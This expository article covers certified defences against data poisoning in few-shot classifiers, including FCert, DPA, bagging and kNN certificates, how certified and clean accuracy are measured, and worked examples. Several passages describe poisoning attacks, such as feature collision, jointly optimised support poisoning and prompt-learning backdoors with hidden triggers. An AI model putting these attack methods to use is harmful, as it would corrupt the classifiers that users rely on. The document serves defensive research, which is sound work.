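# Certified and clean accuracy in few-shot classifiers that resist data poisoning, and what certification costs

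## Few-shot classifiers and how their examples are poisoned

A few-shot classifier sorts inputs into categories after a user supplies only a handful of labelled examples of each. For example, a birdwatcher who wants software to tell five species apart might give it five photographs of each, 25 in all. Ordinary supervised learning usually needs far more labelled data, which in a field like medical imaging may be expensive or may not exist.

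Relying on so few examples makes the classifier easy to influence. Someone who swaps or retouches one of the 25 photographs has altered 4% of the labelled data. Security researchers call this data poisoning. *FCert* (Wang, Zou and Jia, 2024) presented the first few-shot classifier designed to provide a proof against it. The proof guarantees that the answer for a given input stays the same if an attacker alters no more than a stated number of examples, however they are altered. The way a classifier gets from examples to answers strongly affects how many correct answers such proofs can cover, how much ordinary accuracy is lost, and how much computing time and labelled data are needed.

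### From images to vectors

The labelled examples form the support set, and an input that the classifier must label is a query. A task with C classes and K examples of each is called C-way K-shot, so the birdwatcher's task is 5-way 5-shot. Researchers test a method on many small tasks, called episodes, drawn at random from a big labelled dataset. Each episode has its own classes, support set and queries.

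Five photographs per species can be enough because most of the learning happened earlier. An encoder is a large pretrained model that turns an input into a vector, a list of numbers also known as its embedding. Two encoders recur in the work on provable defences. OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million pairs of images and captions, and Meta trained DINOv2 on 142 million images. A good encoder places pictures of the same kind of thing close together, including kinds that the user's task has only just introduced. The user can leave the encoder as it is and classify by comparing vectors. (CLIP has a second encoder for text, which makes it possible to compare a picture with the names of the classes and use no support set at all. That is a zero-shot classifier.)

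Two simple classifiers serve as the standard undefended methods. ProtoNet averages the vectors of each class and picks the class whose average lies nearest to the query. Write $g$ for the encoder and $x_1^c, \dots, x_K^c$ for the examples of class $c$. The class average, or prototype, is

$$e_c = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} g(x_i^c),$$

and the predicted label is the $c$ with the smallest distance between $g(x_{\text{query}})$ and $e_c$. There is nothing to train and there are no settings to tune. Linear probing does involve training, though not much: it fits a linear classifier to the support vectors and their labels, which amounts to drawing flat boundaries between the classes in the space of embeddings.

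One poisoned example can shift a class average enough to change ProtoNet's answer. Suppose an encoder outputs only one number per picture, and the task is 2-way 3-shot. The three dog pictures land at 1, 2 and 3, which average 2, and the three cat pictures land at 7, 8 and 9, which average 8. A query at 4 is 2 away from the dog average and 4 away from the cat average, so ProtoNet correctly answers "dog". Now an attacker replaces the dog picture at 3 with one that lands at −6. The dog average drops to −1, which is 5 away from the query, and the answer becomes "cat". This happens even though the other two dog pictures are still good and the one at 2 is closer to the query than any cat picture.

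Moving one of K vectors shifts their average by 1/K of the distance moved. If the vectors are unscaled, one example can shift the average by any amount. If the user first scales every vector to length 1, one example can shift the average by at most 2/K, or 0.4 in a 5-shot task. This limit may not help much when the classes are similar species whose averages lie close together.

### Changes too small to see

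A real attacker supplies an image and perhaps a label, and the encoder computes the vector from the image, so the attacker can't set the vector directly. A crude attack labels a picture of a cat "dog", which a user who looks through 25 pictures will probably notice. A subtler one, called a clean-label attack, leaves every label correct and changes the pixels slightly.

Feature collision, which Shafahi and colleagues proposed in 2018, shows how this works. The attacker takes an honest picture $x$ of a cat and looks for a small change $\delta$ that solves

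$$\min_{\delta}\; \|g(x+\delta) - g(x_{\text{query}})\|_2 + \lambda\,\|\delta\|_2 .$$

The first term pulls the embedding of the cat picture toward that of the query, a picture of a dog. The second term keeps the change to the cat picture small, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. The altered picture still looks like a cat and is labeled "cat", but its embedding lies among those of dogs. Training a linear probe on it strongly favors a boundary that puts that spot on the cat side. Wang and colleagues show an example in which one such picture, visually indistinguishable from the original, makes the classifier label a dog as "cat".

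Oldewage, Bronskill and Turner (2022), in *Adversarial Attacks are a Surprisingly Strong Baseline for Poisoning Few-Shot Meta-Learners*, wanted a support set that makes the classifier fail on queries in general, not just on one. Their method, adversarial support poisoning, optimises all the altered images jointly. It computes how the loss on a set of known queries depends on each pixel of the support images, working backwards through the step in which the learner adapts to its examples. It then changes the pixels slightly to raise that loss, and repeats the process a hundred times. They tested the altered support sets on queries that the optimisation had not used. For comparison, they ran a "swap" attack that needs less computation. It alters query images to fool a classifier that has already adapted, then puts those images into the support set.

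The attacker targeted Simple CNAPs, a few-shot learner with a small encoder that adapts to each task and a ProtoNet-style final step. The attacker altered 20% of the examples in every class, changing each pixel by at most 5% of its range.

| Dataset | Accuracy before (%) | After joint attack, fresh queries (%) | After swap attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (ILSVRC 2012) | 52.2 | 14.8 | 42.8 |
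| CIFAR-100 | 53.5 | 7.7 | 25.0 |
| Aircraft | 78.5 | 7.2 | 65.3 |
| Birds | 71.4 | 8.9 | 50.6 |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 90.3 | 68.9 | 85.8 |

Accuracy collapsed in most of these runs, but not on the digits. The attacker, however, had the exact model under attack. When Oldewage and colleagues crafted the images on one encoder and used them against a slightly different one trained on the same data, the attack lost most of its effect. With half of the CIFAR-100 support set altered and much larger pixel changes allowed, accuracy fell from 54.5% to 3.6% on the original model, but only from 40.1% to 28.9% on the other. The swap attack lowered accuracy on that second model by about as much. They concluded that poor transfer is an obstacle to using the attack in practice, since attackers rarely know a system's internals.

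That conclusion was fair for a system with a private encoder. It is less reassuring for a classifier built on CLIP or DINOv2, because anyone can download the same weights, and ProtoNet adds nothing that an attacker would have to guess. The attacker would still need a way to get altered pictures into the support set.

*Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Feature Extractors* (2024) provides direct evidence on CLIP too, though from larger training sets. It reports attacks on a classifier that uses CLIP's frozen image encoder, with 1,500 poisoned examples, a 3% budget. Clean accuracy was 92.30%. Poison placed directly in the embedding space cut that by more than 40 percentage points. An attack that had to match the desired embeddings with actual inputs cut it by about 7 points after the removal of anomalous points. Having to produce a plausible image therefore limits an attacker,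 perhaps by a lot, at least when the goal is to lower overall accuracy.

Attacks on a single chosen query tend to do better, but their success varies from one query to the next. In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran clean-label attacks on 100 aeroplane pictures from CIFAR-10, trying to get each one misclassified as each of the nine other classes. The attacker could alter 1% of the training data. On average, 78.94% of attempts succeeded. The attack worked every time for 58.67% of the picture-and-class pairs, and less than 40% of the time for 17.44%. These networks trained from scratch on tens of thousands of images, so the figures don't carry over to a support set of 25. Success plausibly varies there too, because a small shift in the border between two classes is enough to misclassify a query near it. This is one reason robustness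 is proved separately for each prediction.

### Backdoors in few-shot adaptation

The newest attacks on the few-shot adaptation of CLIP-type models target the prompt. In prompt learning, the user freezes both encoders and tunes a few artificial "words" placed before each class name. BAPLe, a 2024 attack on medical versions of CLIP, tunes the prompt together with a faint noise pattern, the trigger. The classifier then works normally on clean images but assigns images carrying the trigger to a class the attacker chose, with a success rate above 90% across several models and datasets. In *BAPLe++*, which builds on this attack, Khan, Nawaz and colleagues (2026) moved infected prompts between four medical models. They found that the backdoor often transfers, but sometimes only in one direction between two models. In *BadPromptFL*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) studied a setting in which many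 participants train one shared prompt without pooling their data. A few malicious participants were enough to plant a backdoor that also worked more than 90% of the time.

These results show that few-shot adaptation of current models is open to attack, but the attacker differs from the one in plain support-set poisoning, who can change only the examples and not the query. In the scenarios of Khan and colleagues, the attacker runs the training as a service or publishes a ready-made prompt. In *BadPromptFL*, the attacker takes part in the training. In both, someone must also add the trigger to the query later. The attack in *Does Few-shot Learning Suffer from Backdoor Attacks?* (2024) is closer to support-set poisoning because it hides the trigger in imperceptible changes to the support images, but it also needs a triggered query.

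### What the attacker may change and know

A proof needs an exact statement of what it is a proof against. Wang and colleagues define two attacks, both with a budget T:

- In a group attack, the attacker alters at most T support examples in total, in whichever classes they like.
- In an individual attack, the attacker alters up to T support examples in every class, so up to C times T in total.

With T = 2, a group attack can alter two of the birdwatcher's 25 photographs, while an individual attack can alter as many as ten. Every group attack with budget T is also a permissible individual attack with budget T, so a proof against individual attacks covers group attacks with the same T, but not the other way around.

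The earlier example with dogs and cats shows how the extra freedom helps the attacker. If the attacker moves one dog picture from 3 to 1.5, the dog average becomes 1.5, which is 2.5 away from the query at 4, and the answer is still "dog". If the attacker instead moves one cat picture from 9 to 4, the cat average becomes 6.33, which is 2.33 away, but the unaltered dog average is only 2 away, so the answer is again "dog". If the attacker makes both changes, the answer becomes "cat", because the cat average is 2.33 away and the dog average is 2.5 away. This attack alters only one example in each class, and neither change is as large as the jump to −6.

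An attacker who alters an example may replace it with any input, including a visibly tampered one, and may change its label. The only restriction is that each class must still have K examples afterwards, because the user decides how many to collect. Changing a label is therefore equivalent to, for example, replacing one of the K dog pictures with a cat picture.

The attacker also knows the clean support set, the classification method and its settings, and the encoder's weights. Lai, Xue and colleagues (2025) assume an attacker with the same knowledge in *Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models*, and count T as a total over all classes. Their classifier uses the class names along with the examples. The attacker cannot change the encoder, which Wang and colleagues assume comes from a trusted provider who has not tampered with it.

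### Defences without proofs

Most defences against poisoning are empirical. Researchers propose a filter, detector or training trick and show that it stops known attacks. In *Towards A Conceptually Simple Defensive Approach for Few-shot classifiers*, Tan, Chong and colleagues (2021) designed a detector for support sets in which an attacker has replaced all the images of one class with altered ones. They noticed that these images agree with one another unusually well, meaning that a classifier given all but one of them labels the remaining one correctly. The detector therefore splits the class at random into a small support set and one held-out image, passes the small set through a filter such as an autoencoder (a network that compresses and rebuilds an image), and checks whether the held-out image still gets the right label. If it doesn't, the detector raises an alarm. The detector performed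 well on two image datasets and three few-shot classifiers. However, an attacker who knows about the filter can look for altered images that still agree after filtering, and the method doesn't rule out that such images exist.

Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, examined defences that use nearest neighbours, training loss and other common signals to remove anomalous points before training. Many earlier attacks failed against these filters, so testing with those attacks alone would have made the filters look sound. Koh and colleagues then designed three attacks to evade the filters. By adding 3% poisoned data, they raised the error of a spam detector from 3% to 24%, and that of a film review classifier from 12% to 29%.

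An attacker may not need to know which defence is in place. In *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026), which studies models that predict a number instead of a class, the attacker knows the training data and the model but not the defence, and tries to keep the poisoned points inconspicuous. The attack got past existing defences, and in some cases the defended model did worse than an undefended one.

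None of this proves that every empirical defence for few-shot classifiers will fail. But a good test result can mean either that the defence is strong or that nobody has tried hard enough to break it, and a user can't tell which from the result alone. Wang and colleagues call this a "cat-and-mouse game". A certificate avoids the problem by covering every altered support set within the budget, including those that no known attack would produce. Certified accuracy counts the correct answers that have a certificate.

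## What clean accuracy and certified accuracy measure

Clean accuracy is the share of queries that a classifier labels correctly when nobody has altered its support set. Certified accuracy is the share of queries whose labels are both correct and certified.

### From one prediction to a score

Write $\mathcal{M}(x; D)$ for the label that a method gives to query $x$ when it works from support set $D$. Write $\mathcal{B}(D, T)$ for all the support sets into which an attacker with budget T could turn $D$. This includes $D$ itself, since the attacker may do nothing. Wang and colleagues define the certified poisoning size of the query as

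$$T^*(x) = \max\{\,T : \mathcal{M}(x; D_p) = \mathcal{M}(x; D)\ \text{ for every } D_p \in \mathcal{B}(D,T)\,\}.$$

This formula doesn't use the true label, so $T^*$ measures only how stable a prediction is. Each query has its own $T^*$. Benchmarks compute it from a clean support set, but an attacker may already have altered a user's support set.

Finding the exact maximum is usually infeasible, even for simple classifiers and weak attackers. In *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) studied an attacker who can only flip labels and wants a linear classifier to give one query a chosen label. They proved that deciding whether fewer than a given number of flips are enough is NP-complete, which makes a fast exact algorithm unlikely, so they computed lower and upper bounds instead. To get the lower bound, they split the training set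 into small parts, found the exact minimum for each part, and added up the results. An attack that works on the whole set also works on every part, so it needs at least that many flips. In one case, flipping two labels out of thousands was enough to let a linear classifier read a handwritten 0 as a 4.

Certificates are lower bounds too. From here on, $T^*$ stands for the number that a method can prove, which may be smaller than the true maximum. Certified accuracy over $n$ queries with true labels $y_i$ and predicted labels $\hat{y}_i$ is then

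$$\mathrm{CA}(T) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}[\hat{y}_i = y_i]\cdot \mathbb{1}[T^*(x_i) \ge T],$$

where $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. At T = 0 the second factor is always 1, so CA(0) is the clean accuracy.

Suppose the birdwatcher now has ten photographs of each of five species and tests a certifiable classifier on ten new photographs. The numbers are invented, and the attack is a group attack.

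| Query | True species | Predicted species | $T^*$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | robin | robin | 4 |
| 2 | robin | robin | 2 |
| 3 | wren | wren | 3 |
| 4 | wren | finch | 1 |
| 5 | finch | finch | 0 |
| 6 | finch | finch | 3 |
| 7 | thrush | thrush | 4 |
| 8 | thrush | starling | 3 |
| 9 | starling | starling | 1 |
| 10 | starling | starling | 2 |

Eight of the ten predictions are correct, so clean accuracy is 80%. Certified accuracy at T = 1 is 70%, because query 5 is labelled correctly but has no proof against even one altered photograph. At T = 2 query 9 also lacks a proof, which leaves 60%. Only queries 1, 3, 6 and 7 still count at T = 3, which gives 40%, and only 1 and 7 count at T = 4, which gives 20%. At T = 5 certified accuracy is zero. A plot of certified accuracy against T therefore starts at the clean accuracy and falls in steps to zero. It can never rise, because a proof for three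 altered photographs is also a proof for two.

### A lower bound on accuracy under attack

The reason for counting this way is that it gives a floor. Let the worst-case accuracy be

$$\mathrm{WA}(T) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \min_{D_p \in \mathcal{B}(D,T)} \mathbb{1}[\mathcal{M}(x_i; D_p) = y_i],$$

the share of queries that stay correct whatever the attacker does, and let $\mathrm{AA}_a(T)$ be the accuracy under one particular attack $a$ with the same budget. Then

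$$\mathrm{CA}(T) \;\le\; \mathrm{WA}(T) \;\le\; \mathrm{AA}_a(T).$$

The left inequality holds because a query that counts towards certified accuracy has the correct label under every permitted support set, so it also counts towards worst-case accuracy. The right inequality holds because worst-case accuracy is the minimum over all permitted support sets, including the one the attack $a$ produces. Worst-case accuracy can't exceed clean accuracy, since doing nothing is a permitted attack. Accuracy under a particular attack can exceed clean accuracy if the attack accidentally corrects more predictions than it makes wrong.

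The formula takes the minimum separately for each query, which assumes that the attacker can choose a different altered support set each time. Levine and Feizi (2020) state this assumption explicitly in *Deep Partition Aggregation*: the attacker may use the full budget on every test example. An attacker who must use the same altered support set for many queries can do no more damage, so the lower bound still holds, but it may be lower than necessary.

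In *SoK*, a survey of proofs against attacks that alter the query, Li, Xie and Li (2020) describe attacks as overestimating robustness and proofs as underestimating it. The two estimates can be far apart. Wang and colleagues ran one individual attack on their own classifier, FCert, in a 15-way 15-shot task with bird photographs, using a setting in which its certificates stop at T = 5. Accuracy was 98.0% without an attack, 94.0% at T = 4, and 53.6% at T = 6. Certified accuracy at T = 6 is zero by construction, so the worst-case accuracy there lies between 0 and 53.6%. At T = 8 the attack brought accuracy to zero, so the worst-case accuracy is also zero and no proof could certify more.

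### Comparing FCert with an undefended classifier

ProtoNet and linear probing have no certificates, so their certified accuracy cannot be computed in the same way. Wang and colleagues attacked them instead. For the individual attack on ProtoNet, they altered T images in every wrong class so that their embeddings collided with the query's, and replaced T images in the correct class with ones whose embeddings were as far from the query's as possible. FCert's certified accuracy was higher than ProtoNet's accuracy under this attack.

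This looks like comparing apples with oranges, but the ordering makes it valid:

$$\mathrm{WA}_{\text{FCert}} \;\ge\; \mathrm{CA}_{\text{FCert}} \;>\; \mathrm{AA}_{\text{ProtoNet}} \;\ge\; \mathrm{WA}_{\text{ProtoNet}}.$$

The comparison favors ProtoNet, because FCert is scored only on the accuracy it can prove, while ProtoNet is tested against only one attack. If FCert still scores higher, its worst-case accuracy on those queries must be higher than ProtoNet's. The comparison probably favored ProtoNet even more in the group attack, where Wang and colleagues altered images in only one wrong class. An attacker who could also alter images in the correct class could do at least as much damage to ProtoNet with the same budget.

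Wang and colleagues conclude that FCert is strictly more robust. This is correct for worst-case accuracy, with the budgets, datasets and encoders for which FCert's certified accuracy exceeds ProtoNet's accuracy under attack. That inequality doesn't give the size of the advantage or show that FCert does better against every attack, since ProtoNet could score higher under a weak one. ProtoNet may also do better on individual queries, because the inequality compares only totals. If ProtoNet had scored higher than FCert's certified accuracy, that would not have shown which method was more robust, because the attack might have been poor.

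Researchers have proved more about a method with 60% certified accuracy than about one with 40%, but the second may have the higher worst-case accuracy and a looser proof. How much this matters depends on how tight the proofs are. For FCert, Wang and colleagues show that one alteration beyond $T^*$ is enough to change the label or produce a tie, as long as $T^*$ is below the method's upper limit. *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jia, Cao and Gong, 2020) proves a weaker kind of tightness for bagging, in which many classifiers each train on a small random sample of the data and then vote. It shows that no larger guarantee could hold for every possible way of training those classifiers, though the particular way used may be more robust than the guarantee shows.

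### What "trade-off" can mean

Researchers often say that a certified defence trades accuracy for robustness. They may mean any of three things, which need different data.

The *clean-accuracy drop* is the accuracy a user loses, when nobody attacks, by replacing an undefended classifier with a certifiable one. If ProtoNet labelled nine of the ten bird pictures correctly and the certifiable classifier labelled eight, the drop would be 90 − 80 = 10 percentage points. Measuring it requires the clean accuracy of both classifiers on the same episodes with the same encoder, but no proofs. A certifiable classifier that uses the class names should be compared with an undefended one that uses them too, because otherwise the benefit of the names could hide the accuracy lost to the defence.

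The *certification gap* is a single classifier's clean accuracy minus its certified accuracy at a stated T. In the invented example it is 20 points at T = 2 and 40 points at T = 3. Computing it requires the predictions and the certified poisoning sizes, but no second classifier. A query in the gap is classified correctly but without a proof that the label is safe. Either some attack within the budget can change the label, or none can and the proof is too loose to show it. Only a successful attack can establish that the label can be changed.

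Clean and certified accuracy can be equal. Levine and Feizi built a classifier for handwritten 1s and 7s whose clean accuracy and certified accuracy were both 95.5%, with the certificate covering 5,952 label flips, almost 46% of the 13,007 training labels. Their method first sorts the unlabelled images into two clusters by appearance. It then uses the labels only to vote on which cluster is the 1s, so an attacker has to flip nearly half of them to change the result. This works because the two digits look so different that the task hardly needs labels, and because the attacker can't alter the images.

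The remaining sense is *how both scores change as someone tunes a parameter*. Measuring this takes a series of runs, with both scores reported for each value. Levine and Feizi provide such a series for Deep Partition Aggregation (DPA), which divides the training data into separate groups, trains one classifier on each, and combines their predictions by vote. The last column gives the largest budget at which certified accuracy is still at least 50%.

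| Dataset | Number of groups | Clean accuracy (%) | Budget at 50% certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 1,200 | 95.85 | 448 |
| MNIST (digits) | 3,000 | 93.36 | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 (objects) | 50 | 70.16 | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 (objects) | 250 | 55.65 | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 (objects) | 1,000 | 44.52 | none |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 50 | 89.20 | 20 |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 100 | 55.90 | 4 |

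On the digits, using more groups lowers clean accuracy by 2.5 points but allows a somewhat larger budget. On the other two datasets, more groups make both numbers worse. Each classifier then trains on so few images that it is often wrong, and a divided vote is easy to overturn. Even on these datasets, more groups can help at very large budgets, because DPA with 50 groups can't certify any prediction beyond a budget of 25.

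In bagging, the parameter is the size of the random samples. Jia and colleagues found that larger samples raised clean accuracy but made certified accuracy fall faster as the budget grew, since a larger sample is more likely to contain a poisoned example. In FCert, the parameter is the number of extreme distances discarded in each class. Wang and colleagues found that raising it increased certified accuracy and left clean accuracy about the same. Lai and colleagues found that the largest permitted value was consistently the best for both scores in their classifier, LeFCert. These tests show little or no trade-off for that parameter, but the certification gap may still be large at the best setting, and clean accuracy may still be lower than that of some undefended classifier.

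### Cases that strain the measure

A classifier that answers "robin" to every query ignores the support set, so no alteration can change its answer and its certificate is unlimited. If all C classes have equally many queries, it is correct on 1/C of them, and its certified accuracy is 1/C at every T. In the birdwatcher's task that is 20%, which equals the invented classifier's score at T = 4 and exceeds its score at T = 5. Certified accuracy handles this case reasonably well, because a classifier can't score above 1/C through robustness alone. The baseline for certified accuracy is therefore 1/C, not zero. A method that scores 15% at some large T in a 5-way task does worse than a constant answer.

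Averaging the certificates gives the "robin" classifier a misleadingly high score. If wrong predictions count as zero, the average certified poisoning size in the table is 1.9. The "robin" classifier averages 10, even though it is right on only two queries, because an attacker may alter all 50 support photographs without changing those two predictions. A similar problem arises in randomized smoothing, which averages a classifier's output over many noisy copies of a query and proves that the label survives any change to the query up to a certain radius. *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2024) proves that a constant classifier can reach any average radius, given enough noisy copies.

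They also compared two classifiers in an example with two equally common classes. One always gives the same label. The other is correct on every input and on 90% of each input's noisy copies. The constant classifier has the higher average radius with 50 copies per input (0.565 against 0.544) and with 200 (0.913 against 0.909), but the lower one with 100 (0.750 against 0.756). Seven of the 13 papers that Sun and colleagues reviewed still claimed the best results in the field solely because of their average radius. Certified accuracy at a fixed T is safer because each query counts at most once, however large its certificate.

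A zero-shot classifier ignores the support set, as a constant classifier does, but is more useful. Its certified accuracy equals its clean accuracy however much of the support set is poisoned. This suggests comparing any certified score with the accuracy achievable without the vulnerable data. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) makes this comparison for a model trained further on new data to distinguish normal from abnormal medical scans. Once an attacker could slightly alter about 500 of the 6,000 examples in a training batch, the guaranteed accuracy fell below the model's accuracy before the further training. Beyond that point, the guarantee is no reason to prefer the new model, even if it does better in practice.

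A wrong prediction can also be certified. The classifier calls the thrush in query 8 a starling, and no attacker can change that by altering three photographs. At T = 3, five of the ten predictions are certified but only four of those are correct, so certified accuracy is 40%, not 50%. This matters in practice because a user sees the certificate but doesn't know the true label.

Finally, the same T allows more alterations in an individual attack than in a group attack. For one classifier, the scores under the two attacks obey

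$$\mathrm{CA}_{\text{group}}(C\,T) \;\le\; \mathrm{CA}_{\text{individual}}(T) \;\le\; \mathrm{CA}_{\text{group}}(T),$$

when the certificates are exact, since an individual attack with budget T lies in strength between group attacks with budgets T and C times T. The formula is too loose to convert one score into the other. In the invented example, it places the individual score at T = 1 anywhere between 0 and 70%. So if one method has 60% under the individual attack and another has 65% under the group attack, nobody can say which has the higher certified accuracy on equal terms. If the first had 70%, it would be ahead, since its score under the easier group attack could only be the same or higher.

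Papers also count changes to the training data differently. Levine and Feizi count insertions and deletions, so replacing one image counts as two changes, and DPA's budget of 9 on CIFAR-10 covers only four replaced images. Jia and colleagues count a replacement as one change. Gupta and colleagues report the number of flips needed for an attack to succeed, which is one more than the number the prediction withstands.

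### Certificates that hold with a stated probability

A deterministic certificate is never wrong if its assumptions hold. FCert, basic LeFCert, and DPA give deterministic certificates. A probabilistic certificate depends on random sampling and may be wrong with a small probability α. Li and colleagues define a deterministic procedure as one that never certifies a prediction that an attack could change, and a probabilistic procedure as one that certifies such a prediction with probability at most α.

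Bagging shows where the α comes from. Its exact vote would require training a classifier on every possible random sample, and there are far too many. Jia and colleagues train 1,000 and use the votes to estimate two numbers: a lower limit on the winning label's share and an upper limit on the runner-up's. They set α to 0.001 for the whole test set, so there is at most a 0.1% chance that even one of the 10,000 test images gets an incorrect certificate. To achieve this they divide α among all images and classes, which makes each estimate cautious. Even if all 1,000 classifiers agree on an image, the lower limit on the winner's share is

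$$\left(\frac{0.001}{10{,}000 \times 10}\right)^{1/1000} \approx 0.982.$$

The method abstains unless the winner's lower limit is above the runner-up's upper limit, and an abstention counts as an error even at T = 0. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) calls this kind of score "approximate" certified accuracy because sampling can't give the exact one. The α accounts only for errors in the certificates, not for the chance that the test queries were unusually easy or hard, which affects deterministic scores just as much.

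Probabilistic scores depend partly on computing time. Jia and colleagues got higher certified accuracy from the same data by training more classifiers. Li and colleagues benchmark probabilistic and deterministic guarantees separately because the two differ in meaning and apply to different kinds of models. Levine and Feizi avoid sampling error by making every step of DPA repeatable. They assign each image to a group by a fixed rule, sort the images before training, and fix the random seeds, so a group without altered images always produces the same classifier.

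## Certificates from majority votes

The certified defences that preceded FCert base their proofs on voting. Many voters each pick a label for the query, and the label with the most votes wins. An attacker who alters only a few examples can change only some of the votes.

Let $v_a$ be the number of votes for the winning label and $v_b$ the number for the runner-up. The most damaging thing a corrupted voter can do is switch from the winner to the runner-up. This takes one vote from the winner and gives one to the runner-up, so the gap shrinks by two. If each altered example corrupts at most one voter, the winner survives any T alterations as long as

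$$v_a - v_b > 2T.$$

The other labels start further behind, so they don't need a separate check. If the gap is exactly 2T, the attacker can force a tie, which a fixed tie-breaking rule may or may not settle in the winner's favour. The calculations below count ties against the winner.

The rest of the work is to find out how many voters one altered example can corrupt.

### Nearest neighbours

The k-nearest-neighbours method (kNN) finds the k labelled examples closest to the query and takes a majority vote among their labels. Jia, Liu and colleagues showed in *Certified Robustness of Nearest Neighbors against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* that this algorithm has a certificate without modification. An attacker who alters one example can push it out of the k neighbours, bring it in, or keep it there with a different label. If one example leaves, exactly one other takes its place. At most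 one of the k votes therefore changes, so the rule above applies directly.

Take a 2-way 5-shot task in which the ten support examples lie at these distances from the query:

| Class | Distances from the query |
|---|---|
| True class | 0.20, 0.25, 0.30, 0.35, 0.60 |
| Rival class | 0.50, 0.70, 0.75, 0.80, 0.85 |

With k = 5, the neighbours are the four closest examples of the true class and the rival example at 0.50. The vote is 4 to 1, so the gap is 3, which is more than 2 but not more than 4, and kNN certifies T = 1. With k = 3, the vote is 3 to 0, so the gap and the certificate are the same. With k = 9, the vote is 5 to 4, so the gap is 1 and kNN certifies nothing.

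The certificate for k = 5 is too cautious. The general rule proves only that the prediction withstands one alteration, but in the few-shot setting, where each class must keep five examples, the prediction withstands two. The rule allows for an attacker who replaces the examples at 0.20 and 0.25 with rival examples right next to the query, which would turn the vote into 3 to 2 for the rival. This would leave three examples of the true class and seven of the rival. If each class must keep five, two alterations can at most narrow the vote to 3 to 2 for the true class. Overturning it takes three, such as moving three rival examples next to the query.

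### Disjoint parts of the data

In DPA, the voters are classifiers trained on separate parts of the data. Levine and Feizi assign each example to a part with a hash function, a fixed rule that computes a number from the example's content. Inserting or deleting an example changes one part and therefore at most one vote. DPA certifies a prediction against a total of $\rho$ insertions and deletions if $v_a - v_b > 2\rho$.

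A replaced example counts as two of these changes, because its new content may place it in a different part and corrupt a second voter. Certifying T replaced examples therefore requires a gap of more than 4T, twice the gap kNN needs.

The hash function causes this doubling, and a few-shot user can avoid it by numbering the five examples of each class and putting all the examples numbered 1 in the first part, those numbered 2 in the second, and so on. If the attacker can alter an example but not its number, the altered example stays in the same part, and a gap of more than 2T is enough again. Gosch, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning*, proved a general version of the DPA certificate that covers both cases. A prediction is safe if the number of changes, multiplied by the number of parts that one change can affect, is at most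 half the gap (with a small correction for ties). Their theorem requires that an example's part depend only on the example and on data the attacker can't change.

In the ten-distance task, splitting the examples by number gives five parts with one example of each class, and each part votes for the class whose example is closer. A part votes for the rival only if it pairs the true example at 0.60 with the rival example at 0.50. If these two are in different parts, the vote is 5 to 0 and DPA certifies T = 2. If they are in the same part, which happens one time in five under a random numbering, the vote is 4 to 1 and DPA certifies T = 1. If a hash function had produced the same parts, the certificates would be T = 1 and T = 0, respectively.

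### Random subsamples

Bagging trains each voter on a random subsample of $s$ examples, drawn with replacement from all $N$. A single altered example can appear in many subsamples, so counting corrupted voters one by one doesn't work. Instead, the proof uses the chance that a subsample is clean. Each draw misses all T altered examples with probability $1 - T/N$, so a subsample contains at least one of them with probability

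$$q = 1 - \left(1 - \frac{T}{N}\right)^{s}.$$

Let $p_a$ and $p_b$ be the probabilities that a classifier trained on a random subsample picks the winner and the runner-up. In the worst case, every contaminated subsample switches from the winner to the runner-up, which lowers $p_a$ by $q$ and raises $p_b$ by $q$. The prediction is safe if

$$p_a - p_b > 2q.$$

This is the same rule, with vote shares instead of counts. Jia and colleagues derive it from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard statistical result about telling two distributions apart, and also cover insertions and deletions.

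In the ten-distance task, suppose each subsample contains two of the ten examples, drawn with replacement. With probability 0.25 both belong to the true class, and the classifier can only vote for that class. With probability 0.25 both belong to the rival, which then gets the vote. With probability 0.50 there is one of each, and the true class wins unless the two distances are again 0.60 and 0.50. In total the true class gets 73% of the vote and the rival 27%, a gap of 0.46. One altered example contaminates 19% of subsamples, so certifying the prediction at T = 1 requires a gap of more than 0.38, and 0.46 is enough. It is too small to certify T = 2, which requires a gap of more than 0.72.

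In practice the user has to estimate these shares. If 730 out of 1,000 classifiers vote for the true class, and the user accepts a 0.1% risk of an incorrect certificate for this query, the lower limit on that class's share is about 0.68. The provable gap is then about 0.36, short of the 0.38 required, so bagging certifies nothing. With the same share of votes from 2,000 classifiers (1,460 votes), it would certify T = 1.

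### More votes, fewer examples behind each

Using more parts increases the maximum certificate DPA can give but leaves each classifier with less training data. In Levine and Feizi's CIFAR-10 experiments, the average classifier was 56.4% accurate with 50 parts, 35.2% with 250, and 23.2% with 1,000. Voting can offset some of this lost accuracy. On handwritten digits, classifiers that were individually only 49.5% accurate produced an ensemble with 93.4% clean accuracy, because their errors were spread over many wrong labels.

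When labels are scarce, a part may not contain a label for every class. Gosch and colleagues applied partitioning to Cora-ML, a network of scientific papers that a classifier sorts into seven topics. With 281 parts, each had four labelled papers on average. Even with 80 parts, clean accuracy was close to 40%, compared with about 79% for the same kind of model without partitioning. They improved on this result by having each classifier label more papers and then train on those labels.

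The same problem is more extreme in few-shot tasks. For their comparison with FCert, Wang and colleagues split the support set into K parts for DPA, trained 1,000 bagging classifiers on C examples each, and used k = K for kNN. All the DPA and bagging classifiers were ProtoNets, which take little compute to rebuild for each new support set. These settings put an average of one example per class behind each vote, which favours robustness about as much as possible.

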